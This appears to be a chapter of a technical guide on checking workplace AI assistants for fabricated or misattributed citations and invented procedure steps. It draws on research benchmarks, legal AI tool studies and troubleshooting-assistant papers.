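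Models that check citations from memory also do poorly on recent papers. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of the sound papers from 2021 to 2023 and 76% of those from 2024 and 2025, most of which appeared after its training data ended. All eleven models tested wrongly flagged about 95% or more of the genuine biomedical papers from 2026. In 89% of those false alarms, the model's stated reason was the date, for instance that 2026 was "in the future".

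Internal documents are usually unfamiliar in the same way. A model from an outside supplier normally cannot tell from memory whether HR-112 exists, so the scores for judging from memory do not apply to a workplace assistant. The results for checkers that look references up are more useful.

### One missing record is not proof

In tests by Kim and colleagues, two models caught more fabricated references when they had access to tools, but they also wrongly flagged more real ones. When GPT-5.1 could run up to five searches per entry in scholarly databases, its recall rose from 84% to 97% and its false-positive rate rose from 41% to 48%. Sonnet 4.6 had access to bibtex-updater, a rule-based checking tool that the researchers had written. Compared with its results from memory in the same month, its recall rose from 78% to 99% and its false-positive rate rose from 13% to 43%.

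The models tended to flag an entry as soon as one search found nothing, but real papers are often missing from one scholarly database or another. To isolate the effect, the researchers searched for every title in the same three databases without the language model, then applied three different rules to the same results.

| Flag the entry if | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any database lacks it | 83.5% | 72.9% |
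| At least two of the three lack it | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| All three lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% |

Flagging an entry only when all three databases lack its title cut false alarms by a factor of 15. It also missed three-quarters of the false entries, because many combine a real title with wrong details and a title search finds the real paper. A better rule also flags an entry when a record contradicts it. Bibtex-updater works this way and reached 82% recall with a false-positive rate of 5.1%.

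A failed search can also look like a missing record. During the project, one database refused the researchers' requests and another began to require an access key. A checker that treats a refused request as "no record found" will flag genuine references as fabricated whenever a database is unavailable.

An audit of the benchmark found that 52 entries labelled as false were real papers. Many came from GPT-5.1, which had sometimes reproduced a real paper when the researchers asked it to invent one. Three language models later judged the 52 entries, and their majority vote accepted only a third as genuine.

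### Sending only the doubtful entries to a model

The two-stage design limits the harm a hasty search can do. Bibtex-updater first labels each entry as verified, false or uncertain. Only the uncertain entries go to a language model, which can run up to five more searches. In the main test, Bibtex-updater settled 882 of the 1,119 entries and passed the other 237 to the model. With Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, the combination reached 99.0% recall and a false-positive rate of 3.7% when entries that neither stage could resolve were counted as false.

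Kim and colleagues call bibtex-updater's result an upper bound and leave it out of their ranking. They developed the tool alongside the benchmark, and the tests attached to each entry partly mirror the tool's steps. The tool may well do worse on errors its makers did not have in mind.

Sonnet cleared only two of the 237 uncertain entries. It flagged 151 and left 84 unresolved, and the scoring counted those 84 as false. Flagging all 237 without consulting a model would have changed only two verdicts, and it would have been mostly correct because at least 216 of the entries were false. The main test therefore provides very little evidence about whether the second stage can clear valid references.

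For a company whose document list has gaps, a test on biomedical papers is a better guide than the main test. Bibtex-updater relies on full author names and exact journal titles, which biomedical records often lack, and it could neither confirm nor reject 71% of the 152 sound entries. The second stage accepted roughly nine in ten of those. Overall recall was 97.5%, but the false-positive rate was 18.9%, five times the rate in the main test.

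The ranking of the checkers also depends on what counts as an error. If flagging a real work with wrong details counts as a false accusation, bibtex-updater alone beats the two-stage version. A company faces the same choice when an assistant cites the right policy but an old version number. The citation needs correcting, but telling an employee that the policy does not exist would be misleading.

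### The same model name, four months later

On 5 May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of the sound entries in the main test. On 2 September it wrongly flagged 15.4%, although Kim and colleagues had used the same model name, instructions, entries and settings both times. Its recall rose from 75% to 91%. Sonnet 4.6's false-positive rate also rose, from 12.7% to 16.1%, and its recall rose from 78% to 92%.

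The researchers attribute the difference to a change in the service behind the fixed name. They reached both models through an intermediary, OpenRouter, so the change could have happened there or at Anthropic, which makes the models. Either way, at a 2% base rate, Opus's precision fell from about 18% to 11% even though it caught more false references. A company that had planned its review work around the May figures would have had twice as many false alarms by September without changing anything itself.

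The usual protection is to test the checker regularly on a fixed set of labelled references. Pinning a dated version of the model also helps where the supplier offers one. The company's own changes need the same test, because rewording the instruction can be enough to change the results. On a sample of 150 entries, a shorter instruction cut GPT-5.1's false-positive rate from 58% to 21%, but also cut its recall from 91% to 72%.

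Of the four checkers in the table above, all but the DOI lookup use models that newer ones have since replaced. Kim and colleagues tested three later models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 100 entries without database access. The models' best runs caught between 64% and 70% of the false entries and wrongly flagged at most one of the 30 sound ones. With so few sound entries, a model that raised no false alarms could still have a false-alarm rate of about 10%. These three models also have successors, so the results are better evidence about methods of checking than about any product on sale in late 2026.

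### Synthetic and real fabrications

Altering real entries is an easy way to produce thousands of test cases, but a checker may score differently on references in actual papers. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, ran the same tools on both kinds. Their synthetic set has 3,586 sound references and 2,500 false ones. The real set has 2,889 sound references and 467 false ones, which the team collected from manuscripts and checked by hand.

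| Checker | Recall, synthetic | Recall, real | False-positive rate, synthetic | False-positive rate, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 78% | 0% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 75% | 94% | 26% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 72% | 17% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 75% | 14% | 14% |
| The team's own system | 97% | 95% | 4% | 5% |

GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the sound references in the synthetic set, but it wrongly flagged 1,379 of the 2,889 sound references in the real set. Anyone choosing a checker based on the synthetic results would have picked GPT-5.2 for its perfect precision.

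Shi and colleagues nevertheless describe the two sets as highly consistent, partly because a statistical test showed that GPTZero caught the same share of false references in each. The test leaves out the sound references, where GPTZero's false alarms nearly tripled. One likely cause is that the sound synthetic entries came from official bibliographic records, while the real ones came from authors' own reference lists, which contain abbreviations and omissions. That does not explain why Sonnet 4.5 improved. The team also found that commercial chat models did not reliably search when told to, so some of the differences between the sets may reflect whether the model searched.

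A third benchmark found similar recall on synthetic and real fabrications. Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, tested their system CiteTracer, which caught 1,154 of 1,156 synthetic fabrications and 929 of 957 real ones. The real cases came from papers that two conferences had rejected because of false references, so somebody had already noticed them, and harder ones may have been missed. The real set also contains no sound references, so it cannot provide a false-positive rate. On the synthetic set, CiteTracer wrongly flagged 34 of 1,023 sound references, or 3.3%.

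All three teams scored their own system on their own benchmark, which favours that system. Kim and colleagues partly addressed this with 341 citations that ChatGPT had written for short literature reviews on 42 topics. Two other researchers, Walters and Wilder, had checked them by hand in 2023. Bibtex-updater caught all 139 wholly invented articles but only 3 of the 12 real articles with wrong authors.

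GPT-5.1 with access to bibtex-updater wrongly flagged 47% of the sound references in the main test, but only 4.5% of those in the ChatGPT citation set. Recall was about 98% in both. The sound references in the ChatGPT set were journal articles that the databases cover well, so searches seldom came back empty or ambiguous. For a company, this suggests that a complete document list may matter more than the choice of model.

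### A third verdict

Unlike most checkers, CiteTracer also has a verdict between "real" and "hallucinated". It labels a reference "potential" when the evidence neither confirms nor contradicts it, for example when an author appears under a nickname or no database records the page numbers. It gave this label to all 28 real fabrications that it failed to flag as hallucinated, so a person would still have looked at them.

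General-purpose models did poorly at this even with the option in their instructions. GPT-5.5 caught 97% of the synthetic fabrications and wrongly flagged 6% of the sound references, but it also called 174 of the 271 "potential" references fabricated. Claude Opus 4.7 called 144 of them fabricated, while CiteTracer labelled all 271 correctly. CiteTracer's score overstates its ability, because Li and colleagues made 180 of these cases by adding details that the databases they consulted did not record.

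A further experiment gives better evidence for treating uncertainty separately. CiteTracer normally sends sound, uncertain and false-looking references to different judges, each with its own instructions. When the researchers used one general judge instead and kept the searches the same, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 95.8 to 20.8 for "potential" references. Evidently, the software needs a rule for when to answer "unknown" as well as the option to do so.

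### Looking up "HR-112, section 4.3"

All three benchmarks consist of scholarly references, so how well their method works on company documents has to be inferred. A company has a clear advantage because it can keep a complete register of its own documents, with each one's number, title, sections, status and link, whereas no database covers all of scholarship.

For the leave answer, the lookup could work as follows:

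1. Extract the reference and put it in a standard form, so that "HR 112" and "HR-0112" lead to the same entry.
2. Look up the number in the register. The assistant's own search index is too incomplete for this.
3. If the document exists, compare the cited section with its table of contents and the cited title with the registered one.
4. If the answer includes a link, test it. Count the link as dead only if the document server itself reports that the page does not exist. A login screen, a refusal or a timeout proves nothing.

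Bibtex-updater follows a similar rule for DOIs and treats one as nonexistent only if DOI.org itself rejects it.

| Result of the lookup | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The register covers every HR document and has no HR-112 | Fabricated reference |
| HR-112 exists, but its complete list of sections ends at 4.2 | Fabricated reference |
| HR-112 has a section 4.3 | Exists; its content still needs checking |
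| HR-112 existed but the company has withdrawn it | Exists, but out of date |
| There is no HR-112, but some regional HR policies are not in the register | Unknown |
| The employee may not open HR-112 | Unknown |
| The register did not respond | Unknown |

In the leave example, no such section exists, so a complete register would settle the matter.

Gaps in the register lead to false accusations if the check treats every missing entry as a fabrication. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 references, of which 20 are fabricated, and the register lacks 10% of the documents behind the other 980. The check would correctly flag the 20 and wrongly flag 98, for a precision of 17%. Calling all missing entries "unknown" removes the false accusations but no longer separates the 20 fabrications from the 98 real references. A company can recover most of the fabrications by recording which series of documents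 are complete. If every HR policy needs a number before it takes effect, a missing HR number is strong evidence of fabrication, unlike a missing wiki page.

A second stage could check the remaining unknowns by searching the regional document stores or asking the department that owns the series. To avoid the error seen in the scholarly tests, it should flag a reference only if every relevant store has responded and none has the document, or if a record contradicts the citation.

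If a citation checker searches with the employee's own permissions, a confidential policy will be missing from the results and look fabricated. If it searches with wider permissions and reports "unknown" for restricted documents but "fabricated" for nonexistent ones, an employee could discover which confidential documents exist by asking about different document numbers. It is safer to show the employee the same message in both cases, such as "This reference could not be confirmed", and keep the exact result in a log for administrators.

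An existence check is also weaker for document numbers than for paper titles. An invented title rarely matches a real paper exactly, but a company's document numbers are short and often run in sequence. If the HR series runs from HR-001 to HR-140 with few gaps, almost any number the model invents in that range will belong to a real policy. The check would then find the document, and perhaps a section 4.3 as well, and pass the reference.

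## Real documents cited for things they do not say: legal research tools

When an assistant answers only from retrieved documents, most of its references are real and pass a check that they exist. The errors are then in what the answer attributes to those documents. In *U.S. v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a US federal appeals court criticized a lawyer whose brief came from CoCounsel, an AI tool sold with the legal database Westlaw. According to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), the authorities cited in the brief were real, but the court found false quotations and misleading arguments.

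Legal research provides the best evidence on this kind of error, because lawyers can check whether the cited case supports the answer. Like workplace assistants, the tools also search a closed collection and write answers with citations.

### What the Stanford study measured

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three commercial tools between March and May 2024. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research searched court decisions, statutes and regulations. Ask Practical Law AI, from Westlaw's parent company Thomson Reuters, searched only practical guides written by the company's own lawyers.

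The researchers asked each tool 202 questions. Eighty were general legal questions, and 70 concerned law that varies by place or had changed over time. Another 22 rested on a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as which judge wrote an opinion. The team registered the questions publicly before the test, so it could not later pick the ones the tools got wrong.

People with legal training labeled each answer by hand as correct, incorrect or a refusal, then examined the citations in the correct ones. If the question is whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, a "yes" is "grounded" if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right, "misgrounded" if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which concerns police questioning, and "ungrounded" if it cites nothing.

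The study counts incorrect or misgrounded answers as hallucinated, and refusals or ungrounded answers as incomplete. The last column below leaves out the incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 45% |

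Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the fourth column only because it often failed to answer. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to contain an error. A fourth labeller who rescored 48 answers agreed with the original label on 85% of them.

These rates are for products that the vendors have since replaced. They also include answers that were simply wrong, so they do not measure misattributed references alone.

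### How a real case ends up supporting the opposite

An earlier version of the study, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), lists examples. Westlaw's tool cited *Doo v. Packwood* for the view that a ban on running a grocery store in a building could be unenforceable. The trial court had taken that view, but the appeals court reversed it in the cited decision. In another answer, the tool said a court had recognized players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life. The cited passage described an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game.

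Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*, the state supreme court decision that struck the law down.

In each case the cited document contains words close to the claim. Court decisions set out the losing side's arguments and the rulings they overturn, so a sentence taken from one can state the opposite of what the court decided. Leave policies rarely include rejected positions, but a company's document store also holds meeting minutes, consultation papers and emails that quote proposals nobody adopted. An assistant that searches those could cite such a proposal as policy.

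The researchers also looked for the causes of the hallucinated answers, and some answers had more than one. Misreading a source contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers and 28% of Lexis+ AI's. Documents that did not apply, because they came from the wrong jurisdiction or a court had overruled them, contributed to 23% of Westlaw's and 38% of Lexis+ AI's.

### The vendors' replies and later tests

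Thomson Reuters at first refused the researchers access to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, so they tested Ask Practical Law AI instead. In Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, a company spokesperson said that this was not the product's intended use and that AI-Assisted Research was the right tool. The company then granted access, and AI-Assisted Research hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

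Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the questions customers ask, and that the study included types of questions it rarely or never saw. That could explain part of the gap, but the company did not publish its test data, so nobody outside could check.

LexisNexis responded in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* that its promise was "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". In practice, this means the links lead to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet that standard by linking every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*. A company buying a workplace assistant should ask whether a vendor means that the cited documents exist or that they support the answer.

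*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) later tested different products from the same vendors on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the US states. Westlaw's survey tool answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI's answered 64%, while answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool reported that Alaska can deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits, but the provisions it cited, which are real and cover food-stamp recovery and child support, do not grant that power.

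The answer key, which came from federal attorneys, was incomplete. The researchers' specialist tool, STARA, gave 181 "yes" answers that seemed wrong, but 135 of them proved correct on review. The commercial tools' true scores are therefore probably somewhat higher than reported, though only 5 of the 47 Westlaw errors that the team rechecked were due to gaps in the key. The Westlaw tool also accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut the context. The two studies used tasks too different to show whether the vendors' tools improved.

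An independent benchmark by the testing firm Vals AI might have settled that. It scores accuracy and the quality of cited sources separately, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). But neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part, as Legal IT Insider noted in *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*.

Users still run into the problem. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

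### How often a citation supports its claim

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, measured bad references and bad content separately. They put difficult questions about law, medicine and research papers to language models, each with two follow-ups, and told the models to cite a source for every factual claim. (A fourth set, on programming, used a different method.)

A model judge then split each answer into claims, looked up the cited source and read its full text where it could, including PDFs. It judged separately whether the reference was correct and whether the source supported the claim. For example, one answer cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper is real, but SimpleQA questions must have answers that do not change over time.

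The table gives the results for questions about research papers.

| Model | Reference wrong | Content not supported | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no web search | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no web search | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% |

Web search removed most of the wrong references but left many unsupported claims. A perfect check of the references alone would have caught only about an eighth of the failed claims from GPT-5.2 with search and about a quarter of those from Opus 4.5.

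The failure rates themselves should not carry over to a workplace assistant, because the team deliberately chose hard questions and newer models have replaced both models tested. The models also could not open PDFs from the links they found, so they often cited papers they had not read in full. That limitation would not explain citation errors by an assistant that receives the source passages.

The judge makes mistakes too. On about 120 claims that two people had also labelled, it matched their agreed verdict on 97% of references but only 88% of content. The two people agreed on 92.5% of the content verdicts. It is harder for both software and people to decide whether a passage supports a claim than whether a reference is correct.

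### Pairing each claim with its cited passage

A check for misattributed references has to test each claim against the passage that the answer cites for it:

1. Split the answer into claims and attach to each one the reference that covers it.
2. Open the cited section and take its text, along with its heading and the document's title.
3. Test whether that text supports the claim.
4. If it does not, test the other source passages and record the result separately.

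Suppose section 2 of policy HR-031 contains the carry-over rule from the earlier leave example (up to five days, with a written request by 30 November). Section 5 lets employees *buy* up to five extra days if they apply to payroll by 31 January. An assistant gives the answer in the left-hand column below.

| Claim and citation | Does the cited section support it? | Does another passage? | Verdict |
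|---|---|---|---|
| You can carry over up to five days (HR-031, section 5) | No, it concerns buying leave | Yes, section 2 | Supported claim, misattributed reference |
| Write to the HR service desk by 30 November (HR-031, section 2) | Yes | Not needed | Supported |
| The company pays out any other unused days (HR-031, section 2) | No | No | Unsupported claim, misattributed reference |

A check that compares the answer with all the source passages at once would approve the carry-over claim, because section 2 supports it. But an employee who clicks the link finds "up to five" in section 5, takes it as confirmation, and may apply to payroll in January, two months after the real deadline.

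Recording the two results separately also shows what to fix. The carry-over claim needs a different citation, while the claim about paying out unused days should be removed. If the check combined both into one "failed" count, the company could not tell whether its assistant was inventing rules or citing the wrong source for real ones.

The result of step 3 depends on how much text the check covers. If it covers the whole of HR-031, it will wrongly accept the citation of section 5, because the rule appears elsewhere in the document. If it covers only one sentence, it can miss context that reverses the meaning, as with the Missouri camping law. A reasonable compromise is to test the cited section first, then read the rest of the document only for exceptions and for signs that the section reports somebody else's view.

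Wrong section numbers are particularly hard to catch. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) inserted errors into excerpts from real legal briefs and added case summaries written by language models. GPT-5, with access to a free case database and web search, caught 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misrepresented content, but only 53% of wrong page numbers. A fifth of the opinions that the tested systems retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, so there was often nothing to check the citation against. A company can avoid this gap by keeping section numbers attached when it splits documents into passages for search.

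Those recall figures came with many false alarms. Only 41% of GPT-5's flags were correct, in a dataset where about a quarter of the citations contained an error. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's coding agent, was correct in 76% of its flags but caught only 63% of the errors.

Some claims have no citation to test. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspected that the software added citations after writing the answer and left out any case that Westlaw had marked as bad law. If so, the safeguard removed the citation that could have alerted a reader and left the false statement in place. A check should therefore report uncited claims separately instead of skipping them.

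### Faithful answers from the wrong document

A claim can match its cited passage exactly and still be wrong because the passage does not apply. The passage may come from an old policy, like the leave policy in the first section, or from a draft or another country's policy.

Magesh and colleagues called an answer misgrounded if it relied on a source from the wrong jurisdiction, even when it described that source accurately. They acknowledged that computer scientists would usually call the same answer grounded. A company comparing vendors' figures needs to know which definition each vendor used, since a tool could score well under one definition and badly under the other.

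A current document can also repeat an outdated rule. When asked about the standard for judging abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test and cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. No court had overturned *Reynolds*, but the cited passage described the test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The answer could pass three checks and still be wrong, because the reference exists, the passage contains the test, and the cited case is still valid. The equivalent in a company is a current FAQ page that quotes last year's travel policy.

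### What better search did for policy questions

In *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026) tested better search as a possible remedy, using a collection of 947 laws, regulations and other policy documents about AI. They trained the search model on labelled examples from the collection and a small language model, Mistral 7B, on people's preferences between pairs of answers. They then asked the system 300 questions drawn from expert commentary.

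| Search model | Answering model | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mistral | 58.1% |
| Original | Mistral | 60.5% |
| Trained | Mistral | 58.0% |
| Original | Trained Mistral | 60.1% |
| Trained | Trained Mistral | 55.9% |
| None | GPT-5.4 | 77.7% |

Training the search model did not improve the answers, and the combination of both trained models scored lowest. Most of the gaps among the Mistral versions are small enough that they could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 did far better without any documents, but that is weak evidence of how it would do on company policies, which an outside model has not seen in training.

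The search results had improved by one measure but worsened by another. On 50 test queries, a score for how near the top the first relevant passage appeared rose from 0.64 to as much as 0.75. But the share of all relevant passages that appeared in the top 20, which were the passages the answering model received, fell from 59% to between 48% and 51%. Part of this fall may be an artefact, because the researchers looked for relevant passages only among the original search model's top 50 results, which favours that model.

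The individual errors are more informative than the averages. One question was about the US defence authorization act for 2026, which was not in the collection. The search returned the acts from earlier years, and some versions of the system presented their contents as the 2026 law. Another question was about the public sector's role in South Korea's adoption of AI. The collection had nothing on that, so the search returned documents from the United States, Singapore, China and Australia, and the answer attributed those countries' policies to South Korea. For a question about Virginia, the search returned a bill from West Virginia.

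Better ranking cannot retrieve a document that is missing from the collection. Mathur and colleagues report that stronger search sometimes made the wrong answers more confident when the document was missing, though they give examples rather than a count. A closely related passage is probably more dangerous than an irrelevant one because it is less likely to lead the model to report that it found nothing.

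A grounding check could catch the South Korean error, but only if each passage is labeled with its country. Without the label, a paragraph that says "the agency shall fund pilot projects" supports the same claim about any country. If the label shows that the paragraph comes from Singapore, the check can reject a claim about South Korea.

### Checking version, date and place

The document register used for the existence lookup can also support these checks if it records each document's status (draft, in force or withdrawn), its start and end dates, the countries and groups of staff it covers, and any document that replaced it. The software then compares those entries with the employee's situation.

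Suppose an employee in Ireland asks how many days she can carry over this year. Each passage below fully supports the answer beside it.

| Cited document | Answer | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Irish leave policy, withdrawn last year | Ten days | Flag: superseded |
| Irish leave policy, draft for next year | Seven days | Flag: not yet in force |
| German leave policy, in force | Eight days | Flag: wrong country |
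| Irish leave policy, in force | Five days | Pass |

The relevant date is the one the question concerns, which may not be today's. An employee asking about an expense claim from last March needs the rules that applied in March. If the policy has changed since then, a system that deletes old policies cannot answer her, and one that always uses the newest version will answer wrongly. The assistant can take the country from her HR record, but she may be asking about a colleague or a planned transfer. If the date or country is unclear, the assistant should ask.

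A document's date does not always show whether a passage in it still applies. Michigan's unemployment code is in force, but it still contains an expired benefit formula for benefit years beginning before October 2000. Afane and colleagues found that STARA presented this formula as the state's current method. They recommend that each question specify the period it covers and whether expired provisions count. For company documents, the check also has to cover dates inside the cited passage, such as "for employees hired before 2020".

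Withdrawal can also be partial. Westlaw's red flag means that a case is no longer good law on at least one point, which may not be the point the answer relies on. If a company amends one section of a policy, flagging every citation of the document would produce needless warnings, so the register should record status by section where possible.

Filtering out unsuitable documents before the model writes, as the Chinese public-service system described earlier does, prevents more errors than checking afterwards. The filter has to remove the passage from the model's input, because removing only the citation from the finished answer would repeat the problem the researchers suspected at Westlaw. Checking afterwards is still useful for documents that reach the model by another route, such as a file the employee uploads.

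Many older company documents have no recorded status or dates. The check should report these as "unknown", because defaulting to "current" would approve the documents most likely to be out of date. The software can catch a current page that repeats an old rule, as in the abortion example, by searching the cited passage for the names and numbers of withdrawn documents, then comparing any rule the passage quotes with the version now in force. This works only if the page names its source, so an FAQ that copies an old limit without attribution will pass until somebody compares it with the policy.

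## Invented procedure steps: troubleshooting assistants

An employee who asks how to fix something has to carry out every step of the answer. One invented, missing or misplaced step can spoil the result, even if every sentence matches a current document that applies to her. The evidence here comes from support engineers at Microsoft, users of a data platform at Tencent and the manuals of a naval shipbuilder, settings closer to a workplace assistant's than court cases are. Only the naval study counted extra steps, and it covered 25 procedures.

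### Copying commands from past incidents

When a cloud service fails, the engineers on call often work from a troubleshooting guide. Unnikrishnan, Goel and colleagues report in *FixItFlow* (2026) that Microsoft's engineers maintain more than 50,000 of these guides. In an internal study, 32% of complaints about the guides concerned missing information and 11% concerned incorrect instructions.

FixItFlow writes new guides from records of past incidents. It uses only resolved incidents with at least six comments from engineers. After the software removes automated messages and duplicates, a language model summarizes what the engineers did, groups similar incidents and writes a guide covering symptoms, diagnosis and mitigation.

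A guide may include a command or database query only if its exact text appears in an engineer's comment. The model may not complete a partial command or work one out from a description. If an engineer wrote only that she had restarted a service, the guide should read "Engineer restarted service (command not provided)".

That wording leaves a visible gap where the model could have made a plausible guess. A guessed command might work, but it might also restart the wrong service, and an engineer under pressure could not tell it from a command a colleague had used.

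Unnikrishnan and colleagues require the model to copy every procedural step and command exactly, but their prompt also asks for two to four detailed paragraphs in each section, which the model has to write in its own words. Exact copying can therefore protect the commands but not the sentences about when to run them.

The rule is also an instruction in the prompt, backed by a checklist for the model to apply to its own output. The paper describes no separate program that looks up each command in the incident records. The Bloomberg assistant's prompt included an instruction to use only the retrieved documents, and employees still received invented links. A separate lookup would be easy to build, because it would only have to search the comments for an identical string.

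Even a perfect lookup would show only that somebody once typed the command. Engineers often try several things before one works, and the lookup would match a failed attempt in the comments as readily as the fix.

### What 26 engineers thought of the guides

The researchers asked on-call engineers to rate the generated guides, and 26 completed the survey.

| Question | Mean score out of 5 | Gave one of the top two ratings |
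|---|---|---|
| Is it easy to read and follow? | 3.46 | 61.5% |
| Do the steps flow logically? | 3.08 | 42.3% |
| Is it factually correct? | 2.92 | 42.3% |
| Is it complete? | 2.62 | 23.1% |
| Are you satisfied with it overall? | 2.58 | 19.2% |

The study gives no count of invented commands, so it cannot show whether the rule worked. The accuracy question covered causes and fixes as well as commands, and a guide can give the wrong cause even if all its commands are real. With so few engineers, the true share of positive accuracy ratings could be anywhere from about 26% to 61%.

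Completeness scored lower than readability, logic or accuracy. That would be consistent with a system that leaves gaps where nobody recorded a command, but the survey did not collect reasons for the scores. One of the two engineers whose interviews the paper summarizes mentioned missing mitigation steps.

Unnikrishnan and colleagues also report that engineers resolved incidents 2.3 times faster when a guide existed. That comparison seems to cover all guides, including those people wrote. Incidents with a guide are also more likely to be familiar ones, which engineers would probably resolve faster even without one.

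### Extra steps from a ship's manuals

The shipbuilder Fincantieri has more than 100 manuals for one naval system, each with hundreds of procedures. Rossi, Mariani and colleagues (2026), in *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?*, picked 25 procedures at random and asked an assistant for each one in four ways. Each question used either the manual's terms or vaguer synonyms, and either named the right document or did not. The assistant retrieved four extracts per question, and a small open model wrote the answer.

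The right extract was among the four in 41% of attempts that used the manual's terms and 19% of those that used synonyms. Finding it is difficult partly because different procedures share the same symptoms. If a pump's vibration readings are missing, for example, the right procedure may be to check the signal cable or to replace the sensor, depending on the cause.

To judge many answers, the researchers had three other language models score how closely each one resembled the correct procedure. Vague wording and a missing document name lowered these scores only slightly. When the researchers read the answers from the best setup themselves, they found a much larger effect.

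| Question (25 of each) | All steps present | Of these, with extra steps | Some steps present | Wrong procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual's terms, document named | 16 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Synonyms, document named | 12 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Manual's terms, no document named | 11 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Synonyms, no document named | 6 | 3 | 5 | 14 |

Even with the best questions, only 9 of 25 answers contained every step and nothing extra. The study does not show where the extra steps came from. The model may have invented some and taken others from a neighbouring procedure. The researchers counted extra steps only in complete answers, so the total may be higher.

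In another test, the researchers removed the right procedure from the collection. The assistant then sometimes gave a procedure meant for a different fault or combined several procedures into one. A current model would probably write better answers than the small one in this study, but it would still have to choose between procedures for faults with the same symptoms.

### Stored procedures at Tencent

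Tencent's assistant for its data platform avoids some of this confusion by first searching a store of 679 standard operating procedures. According to *SiriusHelper* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), each procedure contains the symptoms, the cause, an ordered investigation, the fix and a note of where it came from. Each step of the investigation names what to inspect, what to do and which result means the user should continue.

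If no procedure fits, the assistant turns to internal documents, then the web, and finally the model's general knowledge. An answer based on general knowledge may have no company source for any of its steps.

Some of the procedures come from experts. Language models extract others from old support tickets, writing three drafts of each and comparing them. In the paper's example, the comparison covers only the cause of the fault, so three drafts that agree on the cause get the top score even if their steps differ. An editing model also compares each draft with the ticket, but the paper does not measure how many invented steps it removes. Any invented step it missed would become part of the official procedure, and a grounding check would then approve every answer that repeated it.

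The assistant found the right cause for 73 of 100 difficult tickets. Experts judged 81 of its answers useful, though an answer did not have to be fully correct to get that rating. Without the stored procedures, those figures fell to 63 and 69. Nobody scored the individual steps, so an answer could count as accurate even if it gave a poor fix.

### Why supported steps can still fail

A claim-by-claim check misses omissions, as the leave example showed. It can also miss procedure steps that are in the wrong order, because often no single claim states their order.

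*How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an omission in instructions for selling a share in a jointly owned apartment. In the source procedure, the seller notifies the other owners and waits 30 days to see whether they want to buy. A model left out the wait, so its instructions went straight from notifying the owners to the sale.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested whether detectors notice when real events are presented in a misleading order. They rewrote summaries of television episodes and books in this way and measured each detector by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random accurate text above a random false one. FactScore, which splits a text into single facts and checks each one, scored 0.50, no better than guessing. The best method, in which GPT-4o mini compared the whole texts,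 scored 0.64.

The stories and models in those tests are now old. A current model judge that reads the whole answer would probably notice more. A better model would not help a check that looks at each fact alone, because its input leaves out the order of the facts.

### Matching the answer's steps with the source's

The remedy is to line up the two sets of steps. In *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) do this to score laboratory protocols that language models write. They split each step into an action, its objects and its parameters, such as "incubate", "cells" and "37°C". Their software matches the actions first and then compares the objects. It compares the parameters only if the objects overlap by at least half, because the right temperature is little use if it applies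 to the wrong material.

A version for a workplace assistant could work like this:

1. Fetch the whole source procedure. The naval study cut its manuals into extracts of 400 to 1,000 characters, which can split a long procedure in two.
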